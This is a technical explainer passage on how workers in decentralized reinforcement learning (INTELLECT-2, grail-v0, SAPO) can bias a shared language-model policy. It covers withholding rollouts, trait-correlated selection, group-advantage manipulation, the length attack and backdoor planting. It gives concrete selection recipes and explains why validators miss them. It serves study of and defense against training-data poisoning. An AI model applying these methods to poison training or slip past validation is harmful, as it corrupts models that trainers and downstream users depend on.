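# Biasing a Shared Policy Through Selected or Crafted Rollouts in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning

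## How outside workers supply data to a shared policy

In decentralized reinforcement learning, machines outside the trainer's control produce the text that a language model learns from. The machines' owners may be volunteers, or strangers paid in cryptocurrency. They download a copy of the model, run it on a set of questions and send back the answers. A separate program then adjusts the model according to how well the answers scored. The owners can't edit the trainer's copy directly, but training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well, so anyone who supplies answers has some influence over the result. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) presented what they believe are the first attacks to use this influence.

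### Learning from sampled answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. The model is therefore a *policy*, a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ over responses $o$ to a prompt $q$, where $\theta$ are the model's weights. In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy samples responses, a scoring rule gives each a reward $r(o)$, and an update to the weights makes the higher-reward responses more probable. Researchers call each response a *rollout*, a word that also covers longer sequences in which a model acts and observes the results.

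The quantity to increase is the average reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\, r(o)$. Because $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) \,\big]$$

In the policy gradient method, the trainer samples some responses, works out for each one the small weight change that would make it more likely, and applies that change in proportion to the reward.

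The subscript under the expectation means that the formula averages over responses the policy itself produces, each appearing as often as the policy would produce it. A trainer that samples its own responses meets this condition automatically, but one that receives them from outside workers may not, because a worker can leave out some responses or add ones the policy would hardly ever write.

Raw rewards make updates noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline $b$ from each reward. Any baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected update unchanged, because the probabilities sum to one and so $\sum_o \nabla \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ is zero. The reward minus its baseline is the *advantage*, which is positive for a response that did better than expected and negative for one that did worse.

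Older methods train a second network to predict the reward and use its prediction as the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without the second network. It samples a *group* of $G$ responses to the same prompt and scores them against each other:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In the simplest version, with one update per batch, the trainer then moves the weights along

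$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \hat{A}_i \Big( \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_{i,t} \Big)$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $p_{i,t}$ is the probability that the policy gives to its $t$-th token after the prompt and the tokens before it. Fuller versions multiply each token's term by an importance ratio, which corrects for the policy having changed since the response was sampled, and put limits on that ratio.

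The rewards usually come from a fixed rule. A program compares the final answer to a math problem with the answer key, or runs unit tests on code, and returns 1 or 0. These *verifiable rewards* are convenient for an open network because they need no human judge and any machine can compute them. They also depend on very little of the text. Blagoev and colleagues describe a typical rule, which checks that the reasoning and answer are between the right tags and that the answer is correct.

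Suppose an honest policy attempts an arithmetic problem eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct response gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$, so the eight advantages sum to zero. If only one response had been right, its advantage would have been about 2.65, with −0.38 for each of the others, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If the responses are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal.

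Under this rule, a response's advantage depends on the other responses in its group, so the same correct solution can receive 2.65 or 1.73. The update applies that one number to every token in the response, including any sentence that had no bearing on the answer. Blagoev and colleagues attribute the weakness of GRPO to this use of a single advantage for all tokens.

### Why trainers hand out the sampling

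Most of the computation in this kind of training goes into generating responses rather than updating weights. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports a training-to-generation ratio of roughly 1:4 in a run with a 32-billion-parameter model. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap* relays a similar estimate from Covenant AI, a developer of decentralized training systems, that generation makes up more than 80% of the cost of reinforcement learning. Generation's share probably grows as tasks get harder, since a policy that rarely succeeds needs many attempts before a group contains both successes and failures.

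Generation also splits up easily. Machines answering different prompts don't need to communicate with each other, whereas machines that jointly compute weight updates must keep exchanging data on the scale of the model. A worker needs less memory than the trainer, and a consumer graphics card is enough if the model is small. The worker sends back text, but it has to receive the new weights after an update, which is a much larger transfer. In the INTELLECT-2 run, sending 62 gigabytes of weights to every node took 14 minutes on average.

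The workers would sit idle during those 14 minutes if every response had to come from the newest policy. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore tested how old responses could be without harming training. They repeated an existing training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with responses up to four steps old, and the reward curve matched that of the run with fresh responses. This tolerance makes it more practical to use slow, scattered machines. Using older responses also means that the trainer routinely accepts text that its current policy did not generate.

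### INTELLECT-2, grail-v0 and SAPO

INTELLECT-2, from Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing power and training tools, lets outsiders generate rollouts but leaves policy updates to trusted parties. Training started from QwQ-32B and used a dataset of 259,000 math problems and 26,000 coding problems. The task reward was either 1 or 0, with no partial credit for passing some of the unit tests. The team then subtracted a length penalty from this reward. Each prompt included a target number of tokens, and a response lost 0.0003 for every token above or below the target, or 0.3 for missing it by a thousand.

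One step went as follows:

1. Relay servers passed the latest weights to the workers, which compared a checksum to make sure they had the right file.
2. Each worker asked which step still lacked rollouts, derived its prompts from a seed, and generated responses. A full step needed 16 responses to each of 256 prompts, 4,096 in all.
3. The worker uploaded a file with the rollouts, their rewards and a compact proof of the computation behind them.
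4. Validators, which Prime Intellect also trusted, checked a random part of the submissions, usually within a minute. If a file failed, its sender lost its place in the pool and was "slashed", the blockchain term for forfeiting a deposit.
5. The trainer collected groups with differing rewards until it had a full batch, then made eight updates.

The trained model gained about two points on the AIME 2024 math competition (76.6 to 78.8) and lost about two on a test of following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute these small changes partly to a starting model that had already had a good deal of reinforcement learning. The result convincingly shows that the training system runs, but the experiment did not test what a hostile worker could do.

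grail-v0 has a similar division of labor but pays its workers by competition. It ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network whose "subnets" each set a task and pay participants, called miners, in tokens. According to Templar Research's *grail-v0*, the system had many miners, a set of validators and a single trainer, all exchanging files through shared cloud storage. Time ran in windows of 30 blocks, about six minutes. Miners generated rollouts in one window using the checkpoint from the window before. In the next window the validators checked those rollouts, and the trainer was already learning from them.

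That overlap is a deliberate trade of safety for speed. Templar Research argues that a cheating miner could affect only a single window before being detected and banned, and reports that such an effect did not destabilize its runs. This argument applies only to cheating that the validators detect, and manipulation that passes their checks could continue window after window. The trainer also draws on miners with a good record, which provides some further protection because a newcomer cannot have much effect immediately.

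Pay rose steeply with the number of valid rollouts, and miners responded by producing more. One A100, a data-center graphics processor, produced about 128 rollouts per window with the standard software, while the top miner produced more than 7,000. The trainer received three to four times as many rollouts as it could use and kept the groups it rated most informative. Over 100 windows, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark rose from 12.7% to 47.6%. This was close to the result of a conventional single-site run, though Templar Research compared only one run of each.

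*Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) presents SAPO, short for Swarm sAmpling Policy Optimization, which was designed at Gensyn, a company building a network for decentralized machine learning. SAPO has no central trainer and no single shared policy. Every node trains its own model, partly on text that other nodes share. In each round, a node picks questions, generates several answers to each, and broadcasts some of the results. Each broadcast item contains the question, the correct answer, the node's own responses and a description of how to check them. Each node then builds a training set from $I$ of its own items and $J$ items from the common pool, computes the rewards itself, and updates its model.

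In the controlled experiment, eight copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter model worked on procedurally generated puzzles for 2,000 rounds, with eight responses per question. Total reward was 562 without sharing and 1,093 with four local and four external items per round, a gain of 94%. Part of the gain may not come from sharing itself, because nodes that sampled from the pool could first discard items with zero advantage and the isolated nodes could not. With two local and six external items, the total fell to 946 and the models repeatedly learned and forgot. Amico and colleagues attribute this partly to strong models absorbing the answers of weaker ones. Gensyn's *SAPO, Efficient LM Post-Training with Collective RL* reports that in a public trial with thousands of volunteer nodes, mid-sized models gained consistently and stronger ones only marginally.

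Two remarks in the SAPO paper bear directly on manipulation. The team at first gave a separate reward for correct formatting, then dropped it because the right format spread through the swarm almost immediately without one. The main reward also favored the format, since the checking program had to find the answer, but this is still an innocent example of a surface feature passing from model to model through shared rollouts. The paper also points out that a node need not train at all and that humans could in principle supply the responses, so the rules allow handwritten rollouts.

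### What is running in 2026

None of these systems appears to have an official run open to the public at the end of 2026. Gensyn's *RL Swarm (Paused)*, the documentation for the network that ran SAPO, lists no official swarms and directs readers to community-owned ones. Gensyn has shifted its focus to a prediction market called Delphi.

Grail was the post-training subnet of Covenant AI, which left Bittensor on April 9, 2026 after a dispute over who controls the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, said the team would continue its work on decentralized training elsewhere. Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves rejected Dare's accusations and, according to index.vn, said Covenant's three subnets had not been running anyway.

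INTELLECT-2 was an experiment that lasted about two weeks. It is unclear whether Prime Intellect still runs a pool that anyone can join. The company's recent output suggests a different focus. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes a coding agent that rewrote itself with a swarm of more than 2,000 agents, running on the company's own inference service and sandboxes.

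Open post-training continues in other forms. On *Bittensor Subnet 47*, miners train a 4-billion-parameter model themselves and publish both the trained model and 10,000 rows of rollouts. Validators then replay 320 of those rows, chosen after the miner has committed to them. Because miners also update the model, the question of what rollouts alone can do to someone else's model hardly arises. INTELLECT-2, grail-v0 and SAPO remain the better-documented cases of a model learning from text generated by outsiders.

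### Who fills a group, and what a worker controls

GRPO scores each response against the others in its group, so it matters who supplies those others. Blagoev and colleagues distinguish *vertical* generation, in which one worker supplies the whole group for a prompt, from *horizontal* generation, in which several workers each supply part of every group. Their experiments used four workers and batches of 32 prompts with 12 responses each. In vertical generation each worker would answer 8 prompts 12 times, and in horizontal generation each would answer all 32 prompts 3 times. Either way, a single attacker contributes 96 of 384 rollouts, or 25%, but in vertical generation it also controls all the responses its own are scored against.

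SAPO is vertical, because a node broadcasts its full set of answers to a question. The miners in grail-v0 also submit groups of answers. INTELLECT-2 is probably vertical too, because its workers report advantages along with rewards, and a worker could not compute an advantage without the rest of the group.

Blagoev and colleagues' definition of vertical generation also lets workers choose their own prompts. Prompt choice is better treated as a separate power, since INTELLECT-2 and grail-v0 give a worker whole groups without letting it choose the prompts. The table shows what each design lets a worker control.

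| | INTELLECT-2 | grail-v0 | SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A seed fixes them; validators repeat the draw | The system assigns them; validators check the match | The node chooses its own |
| Tokens | Worker's machine produces them; validators test for the right model | Same, on a sample of rollouts | Unrestricted |
| Number of samples drawn | Known only to the worker | Known only to the miner | Known only to the node |
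| Which samples to send | Worker's choice within the assigned prompts | Miner's choice within the assigned prompts | Node's choice |
| Rewards | Worker reports them; validators check that they fall within bounds | Miner reports them; validators recompute a sample | Receiver computes them, using the sender's answer key |
| Token probabilities | Trainer computes its own | Miner reports them; validators compare a sample | Receiver computes its own |

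INTELLECT-2 selects a worker's prompts using a seed equal to its node address times the step number, plus the number of files it has already submitted in that step. A worker can't get different prompts by submitting nothing, because the count doesn't advance and the same prompts come up again until the step ends. In grail-v0, according to Grail's *Miner Setup*, the randomness for each window comes from a public random-number service and the blockchain, and the trainer decides which kind of task is active.

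Neither system controls which responses a worker sends. A worker can answer its assigned prompt fifty times and send only sixteen of the answers, and none of the checks that the two teams list would detect the thirty-four it left out. This gap follows from the published designs, and neither team reports that anyone exploited it.

The systems also differ in how they handle rewards. In INTELLECT-2, workers run the model's code against the unit tests themselves, so a worker could report a 1 for code that failed, and a bounds check would not catch it. In SAPO, each receiver does its own scoring and doesn't rely on reported rewards, but the sender supplies the answer key with the question and could falsify it. The INTELLECT-2 trainer ignores any probabilities workers could report because the generation software's values turned out to be numerically unstable, not for security reasons.

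Blagoev and colleagues assume that an attacker knows the reward rule and the correct final answers, as every honest participant in their setting does, and can get worked solutions from the dataset, the internet or the model in training. They also assume that several dishonest nodes can cooperate. These assumptions favor the attacker, but they are realistic when benchmarks are public and reward code is open source.

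### What the attacker may want

A saboteur wants to make the model worse or the training run fail. This is the oldest goal in poisoning research and probably the easiest to notice, because rewards or benchmark scores fall. Blagoev and colleagues tested a variant that is harder to spot, in which the poisoned model still answers correctly but at much greater length, making it more expensive to run.

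An attacker who wants to plant a specific behavior needs the model to keep improving at its tasks while it also picks up, say, a fixed phrase or the habit of importing a software library that the attacker owns. The attacker's rollouts must therefore keep earning good rewards, so the training curve looks healthy throughout. If the behavior appears only when a chosen trigger is in the prompt, it is a *backdoor*, and ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it.

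The third kind of attacker wants to be paid for less work and may not care what the model learns. Long responses take more compute to generate, so a worker gains by cutting them short. Jaghouar and colleagues anticipated this and required each response to either run to the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1. On its live network, Templar Research saw some miners write their responses with a smaller, cheaper model and use the correct one only to produce the proof.

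A trainer that accepts rollouts from a smaller model pulls its policy toward that model's writing, whether or not anyone intended it. Motive does affect how an attacker behaves. A miner cheating for money wants to submit many rollouts and will stop when penalties exceed the savings. A saboteur may be willing to lose the deposit. Someone planting a behavior has to stay in good standing for as many updates as the policy needs to learn it, and so has the strongest reason to send rollouts that pass every check.

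## Withholding unfavorable rollouts

A worker can influence training by sending only some of its answers, without altering any of them. Each answer it sends is a genuine output of the right model, with an accurate reward. But leaving out the rest changes how often the trainer sees each kind of answer, and the policy gradient depends on those frequencies.

### Selection as a change of reward

Suppose a worker samples rollouts honestly and submits each rollout $o$ with probability $s(o)$. An honest worker submits everything, so $s(o) = 1$ throughout. A selective worker sends the trainer rollouts from a different distribution, $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)\, s(o)/Z$, where $Z = \mathbb{E}[s(o)]$ is the fraction of its samples that it submits. Averaging the trainer's usual update over this distribution gives

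$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\, \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, s(o)\,(r(o) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) \,\big]$$

(This leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which only rescales a group's update.) Honest sampling would produce the same update if each rollout's reward, after subtracting the baseline, were

$$\tilde{r}(o) = \frac{s(o)\,(r(o) - b)}{Z}$$

The trainer's scoring rule is the same as before, but the policy moves as if someone had rewritten it.

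A rollout that the worker always withholds has an effective reward of zero, the same as a rollout that scored exactly at the baseline. Withholding therefore removes the penalty for a wrong answer or the reinforcement for a correct one, but it can't make the trainer penalize the withheld answer.

In GRPO the baseline is the group's mean reward, so it also comes from the selected rollouts: $b = \mathbb{E}[s\,r]/Z$. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, derived what happens with this baseline when a trainer drops unfinished rollouts. Their calculation, which applies the quotient rule to the average reward of the rollouts that remain, carries over to any fixed selection rule:

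$$\nabla_\theta\, \frac{\mathbb{E}[s(o)\, r(o)]}{\mathbb{E}[s(o)]} = \frac{1}{Z}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\, s(o)\,(r(o) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) \,\big]$$

The left side is the gradient of the average reward *among submitted rollouts*. The trainer therefore raises this average instead of the policy's overall reward, as intended, and the average can rise while the policy gets worse at everything the worker leaves out. Submitted and withheld rollouts both have an average effective reward of zero, so the update has no direct tendency to make the submitted kinds more common.

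### Why the worker needs wrong answers

Sending only correct answers fails when one worker fills the group, because identical rewards provide no training signal. If the trainer instead used a baseline from outside the group, such as a fixed 0.5, it would treat every correct answer as better than expected and reinforce whatever the answers had in common. In horizontal generation, other workers' wrong answers make the rewards within a group differ, so an attacker could send only correct answers that show the trait it wants to spread.

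A worker can't spread a trait by submitting only answers that have it, right and wrong alike. The trainer reinforces the correct answers and penalizes the wrong ones by the same total amount, so the trait stays about as common as it was. The trait spreads only if it correlates with reward among the submitted rollouts. A worker that fills the whole group therefore needs correct answers that have the trait and wrong answers that lack it.

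By withholding rollouts, a worker can reinforce a trait that has no bearing on correctness, such as opening an answer by restating the question. Suppose half of the policy's answers are correct, half show the trait, and the two are independent. Groups from an honest worker do not reinforce the trait on average, because it is equally common among correct and wrong answers. A dishonest worker can keep sampling until it has four correct answers with the trait and four wrong answers without it, then submit only those eight. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every answer with the trait has an advantage of +1 and every answer without it has −1. All eight rollouts are genuine, and an honest worker would submit a group like this by chance about once in 940 groups.

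The effective rewards show what the policy learns from this. The baseline is 0.5, and the worker uses two of the four kinds of answer, so $Z = 0.5$.

| Kind of answer | Share of samples | Reward minus baseline, honest worker | Effective reward, selective worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with trait | 1/4 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Correct, without trait | 1/4 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, with trait | 1/4 | −0.5 | 0 |
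| Wrong, without trait | 1/4 | −0.5 | −1 |

Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let $t$ be 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 otherwise. The honest column is $c - 0.5$ and the selective column is $c + t - 1$. Constants don't affect the expected update, so the worker has kept the incentive for correctness intact and added an equally strong incentive for the trait. The policy should keep improving at its task, and its reward curve would show little sign of the added incentive.

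If attackers fill only a fraction $\alpha$ of the groups, the combined effective reward is $c + \alpha t$ plus a constant. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the trait $t$ has a quarter of the weight of correctness $c$. The honest groups don't counteract this, because in them the trait is unrelated to reward. These weights hold for the first update and shift as the policy changes.

The extra sampling is manageable in this example. Each draw has a one-in-four chance of being a correct answer with the trait and the same chance of being a wrong answer without it. Collecting four of each takes about 20 draws on average, roughly two and a half times the eight that an honest worker needs, and 32 draws are enough in 95% of cases. For the groups of 16 that INTELLECT-2 used, the average would be about 38 draws.

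Rare traits take many more draws. If one answer in a hundred shows the trait and half of the answers are correct, finding four correct answers with the trait takes 800 draws on average. The worker could instead find just one, in about 200 draws, and submit it with seven wrong answers, which would give the correct answer an advantage of 2.65. But a worker can't select a phrase that the policy never produces, so an attacker who wants to introduce something new has to write it into a rollout.

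The attack also gets harder as it succeeds. Once 90% of answers are correct and 90% show the trait, only 1% are both wrong and lack the trait, so collecting four of them takes about 400 draws. Withholding should require the fewest draws for common habits on problems of medium difficulty.

### Why a fixed prompt leaves the answers open

A worker that chooses its own prompts can also bias training by choosing some more often than others, which gives them more weight in the average that the trainer maximizes. Jaghouar and colleagues were concerned that workers would pick easy problems or ones they had already completed. The mix of problems seems to matter a lot. In their tests, a 7-billion-parameter model barely improved on a math dataset until the team kept only the problems that the starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts. An attacker could also look for questions where successful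 answers naturally show the trait it wants.

INTELLECT-2's seeded assignment largely prevents this. This protection may be weaker if new node addresses are easy to get, because the formula is public and uses the address, so someone could work out in advance which prompts an address would be assigned.

The seed fixes the prompt, but the worker's machine still makes the random choices that produce each answer. Two honest workers with the same prompt would give different answers, so a validator has no correct set of sixteen answers to compare with the one it received. It can check that each rollout came from the right model, ended properly and has plausible token probabilities. A selected rollout passes these checks because it is genuine, and the evidence of selection is in the rollouts the worker withheld. A system could also try to fix the sampling randomness, if different machines can reproduce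 one another's samples.

Time puts some limit on withholding. In the INTELLECT-2 run with shorter target lengths, the first file arrived about 10 minutes after the new weights reached the workers, and the trainer had enough verified rollouts for a batch after about 22 minutes. A worker that generated two and a half times as many answers on the same hardware would submit fewer groups, and some would come too late. An attacker with faster machines could make up the difference. Jaghouar and colleagues report that nodes with full sets of H100s, which are powerful data-center processors, delivered their batches earlier than others.

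### The length attack

Apparently, no published experiment has tested a worker that fills whole groups with genuine rollouts and biases the policy only by withholding the rest. The closest is the length attack by Blagoev and colleagues. For each question, the attacker sampled 80 answers from the model in training and submitted the longest of those with the highest reward. Honest models then learned to write long answers. The team calls this a denial-of-service attack because long answers tie up the machines of whoever later runs the model.

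The main test used vertical generation, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, grade-school math problems and a malicious share of 25%. Averaged across five runs, the honest models' answers more than doubled in length over 100 iterations. The effect was much larger in horizontal generation. It was also much larger with 3-billion-parameter models, which Blagoev and colleagues attribute partly to a greater capacity for long reasoning. The experiments limited the prompt and answer together to 1,024 tokens. Raising the limit to 1,280 or 1,536 did not lengthen the answers much further, so the limit alone probably doesn't explain where the growth stopped.

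In another test, the length attack worked about as well without the answer key. The attacker sampled several solutions, treated the most common final answer as correct, and chose its submissions accordingly. Majority voting should become more reliable as training improves the model, so keeping the answers secret offers little protection on tasks the model can already often solve.

Neither of the team's two defenses stopped the attack. In the first, honest nodes run each incoming answer through their own copy of the model and check that every token is among the 50 most likely at its position. The attacker's long answers pass because the same model wrote them. In the second, a separate 14-billion-parameter model judges each answer and sets its reward to zero if it finds an error or irrelevant material. A long solution with correct steps contains little for the judge to penalize. Blagoev and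 colleagues recommend a maximum length suited to each task, which would limit the damage, though a tight maximum would also cut off honest answers to hard problems.

This is good evidence that selecting among a model's own samples can shift its behavior a long way, but weaker evidence about pure withholding, because Blagoev and colleagues advise an attacker who controls a whole group to fill half of it with gibberish that earns zero reward. The contrast in rewards then comes from fabricated text. Genuine wrong answers would produce the same advantages, since these depend only on the rewards, and unlike gibberish they would pass a check on token probabilities. They might even work better if they were also short, because the trainer would then penalize brevity while reinforcing length.

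### When the trainer selects

More evidence comes from trainers that select among their own rollouts on purpose. *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah et al., 2025) introduced Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO) to stop reinforcement learning from making answers longer and longer. For each problem, the trainer samples $G$ answers, ranks them by a chosen property such as length, and keeps the top $k$. It computes the reward mean and standard deviation from the kept answers alone and gives the others zero advantage, so the update is almost the same as if the trainer had never received them.

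The team trained Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, for 100 steps on math problems. Ordinary GRPO with groups of eight raised its average answer length from about 9,500 to 13,000 tokens. With the same reward, GFPO removed much of that increase. The averages below cover five science, math and coding benchmarks.

| Answers kept for training | Average length (tokens) | Share of GRPO's increase removed | Accuracy |
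|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 of 8 (GRPO) | 13,000 | 0% | 72.1% |
| Shortest 6 of 8 | 12,900 | 4.8% | 72.7% |
| Shortest 8 of 16 | 12,000 | 29.7% | 73.4% |
| Shortest 4 of 16 | 11,500 | 44.2% | 72.0% |
| Shortest 4 of 24 | 11,000 | 58.2% | 72.3% |
| Highest reward per token, 8 of 16 | 10,200 | 79.5% | 71.7% |

On individual benchmarks, keeping the shortest 4 of 24 answers removed 46% to 71% of the increase in answer length, and selecting by reward per token removed 71% to 85%. None of the accuracy differences from GRPO were statistically significant. The fraction kept mattered most, and keeping a quarter to a third worked best. A worker that must submit sixteen answers would have to generate 48 to 64 to select this strictly.

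By the derivation above, keeping the shortest answers regardless of reward does not directly push the policy toward brevity, so two features of the set-up probably contributed to these results. The reward already favored shorter correct answers, although that alone had not stopped GRPO's answers from growing. The training objective also included a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from an earlier version. Shrivastava and colleagues write that selecting the shortest answers relies on this penalty to make very late tokens less likely, since the kept answers provide no training signal for tokens past their own length. Selecting by reward per token does provide that signal, because it keeps some long wrong answers, which then receive the largest penalties. This method had the strongest effect on length.

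A later attempt to reproduce the shortening failed. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) used GFPO to train two models of about 1.5 billion parameters, keeping the shortest 8 of 16 answers. The answers became longer than in a comparison run with no length control, especially late in training. They appeared shorter early on only because the software measured their length after filtering. Nohara and colleagues suggest that the filter removed long wrong answers that the trainer would otherwise have penalized. Their set-up had no KL penalty and no reward for brevity, which fits the explanation above, though the models differed too. A worker that copied the simplest version of GFPO might therefore fail to shorten the shared policy's answers, or might make them longer.

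*Drop the Act* (2026) presents a filter that avoids this problem. A small classifier called a probe scores each rollout for reasoning that the model writes for show, and the trainer sets the reward and advantage of flagged rollouts to zero. These zero rewards still count in the group mean and lower it, so the remaining correct answers get larger advantages and the update favors unflagged reasoning overall. An outside worker can't get this effect just by withholding a rollout, because a withheld rollout doesn't enter the mean. The worker would have to submit a low-scoring answer in its place.

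### Attacks that only choose or reorder clean data

Selection can also carry a hidden preference in other kinds of training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examines Logit-Linear Selection, a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that selects from existing pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The method scores each pair using a biasing instruction, such as one to be extremely sycophantic, and keeps the highest-scoring pairs. Training on these pairs raised the targeted trait compared with training on a random subset, and the effect carried over to models other than the one used for scoring. The method added no new text, and the prompts in the data were unrelated to the trait. Because the models were trained directly on preference pairs, without rollouts or groups, the results don't show how strong the effect would be under GRPO.

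The idea goes back at least to 2021, when Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues attacked classifiers without adding or changing any training data (*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*). Standard training assumes that examples arrive in random order. The attacker trained a second model alongside the target, used it to estimate how badly the target did on each example, and rearranged the examples by that estimate. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, rearranging examples across batches cut test accuracy from 90.5% to 26.1% in the strongest version. Changing only the order of whole batches lowered accuracy by about 11 to 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and made almost no difference on a news classification task.

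The same team planted backdoors with clean images. They searched for ordinary images whose combined gradient resembled that of a poisoned batch, so that training on them moved the weights in nearly the same direction. The trigger then worked 91% of the time when the attacker had access to the target model. Without access, it worked 68% of the time, compared with 99% for a conventional attack that used altered images. The results with and without access varied between runs by 13 and 19 percentage points, respectively.

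This attacker controlled everything the model trained on, whereas a rollout worker usually supplies only a share. However, the worker can keep sampling until it finds what it needs. Shumailov and colleagues could choose only from a fixed dataset, and they note that their attack is more effective with a larger one. A worker in an open network also has the current weights, so it could compute the gradient of any rollout before deciding whether to send it. No one appears to have tried this with language-model rollouts.

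### Slow rollouts and bias without an attacker

A network can select rollouts by accident. Some rollouts take much longer to generate than others, and a trainer that uses whatever arrives first will get too many short ones. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describe this problem at the start of training, before the long rollouts have had time to finish. The Solar report warns that the policy could learn a false connection between length and reward. DeepSeek's system can discard some of the early short rollouts. Solar's system generates several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update and then draws from every range of lengths.

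Discarding old rollouts can have a similar effect later on. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) studied a system that generates rollouts and trains at the same time, so a rollout that takes a long time to generate may be several policy versions old by the time it is finished. Groups from harder prompts, which the model answered correctly less often, tended to be older. A filter that rejected the oldest rollouts therefore removed more of the hard problems.

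With this filter, an 8-billion-parameter model earned more reward late in training than one trained on fresh rollouts, but scored lower on held-out math benchmarks (39.2% against 41.1%). Li and colleagues conclude that easier training data may explain part of the higher reward. Training without a filter scored lower still, at 36.3%. Another version of the filter was more lenient toward slow rollouts if their text was still about as likely under the updated policy, and it scored 41.3%.

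Whether discarding rollouts harms training depends partly on how they are chosen. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RollVerify*, found that age was a poor guide to which rollouts hurt training. When they instead discarded rollouts by how much the policy's token probabilities had changed, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 29.9% on the AIME 2024 math competition, about the same as with fresh rollouts (29.4%). Discarding by age gave 21.2% at best. The stricter filter discarded so much work that it used more computing time than training on fresh rollouts. Their preferred method pauses unfinished rollouts, cuts off the part that no longer fits the policy, and continues from there, so long answers stay in the data.

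Zhou and colleagues provide the clearest case of harm. They studied rollouts that hit the length limit before reaching an answer, which trainers often drop because their rewards are a poor measure of the reasoning. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on coding problems with Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method that gets its baseline from a second network, the critic. When they dropped unfinished rollouts from the training of both networks, the average reward of finished rollouts rose, as the derivation predicts. But the share of unfinished rollouts climbed toward 100%, because the objective did not penalize hitting the length limit, and overall reward stayed low.

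Zhou and colleagues partly fixed this by training the critic on every rollout while still training the policy only on finished ones. Unfinished rollouts usually earn less, so including them lowers the baseline and makes finishing count as better than average. The change led to higher reward and fewer unfinished answers, though the run still had a sudden setback around step 160. The fix works because the trainer still has the rewards of the rollouts it drops. If an outside worker withheld rollouts, either deliberately or because its machine was too slow, the trainer would lack the rewards needed to correct the baseline.

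## Changing advantages by controlling the group

Withholding changes which rollouts reach the trainer, and those that arrive also affect one another's advantages. A worker that supplies part of a group can therefore strengthen or weaken the training signal from other workers' rollouts without altering them, and one that supplies the whole group can set every advantage in it.

### How the rest of the group sets a rollout's weight

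If rewards are 0 or 1 and a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, the mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The advantages are then

$$\hat{A}_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

A correct answer's advantage is largest, at $\sqrt{G-1}$, when it is the only correct answer in the group ($p = 1/G$). Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ for rewards of any kind. This is because a group's advantages sum to zero and their squares sum to at most $G$. If one rollout has advantage $A$, the other advantages sum to $-A$, so their squares sum to at least $A^2/(G-1)$. Adding $A^2$ gives a total that can be at most $G$, so $A^2 \le G-1$.

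*TRiMS* (2026) points out that with binary rewards, the squared advantages sum to exactly $G$ in every mixed group. A group with one success in eight therefore has the same total as a group with four, but most of it comes from a single rollout. The table gives the values for a group of eight. Its last column is the sum of the correct answers' advantages divided by eight, as in the GRPO update.

| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one | Combined pull of the correct ones |
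|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1.29 | −0.77 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |

Suppose honest workers supply six of the eight rollouts in a group, and one of the six is correct. If an attacker adds two wrong answers, the correct honest rollout gets an advantage of 2.65. If the attacker instead adds two correct answers, that advantage falls to 1.29, and the attacker's text gets two thirds of the group's positive reinforcement.

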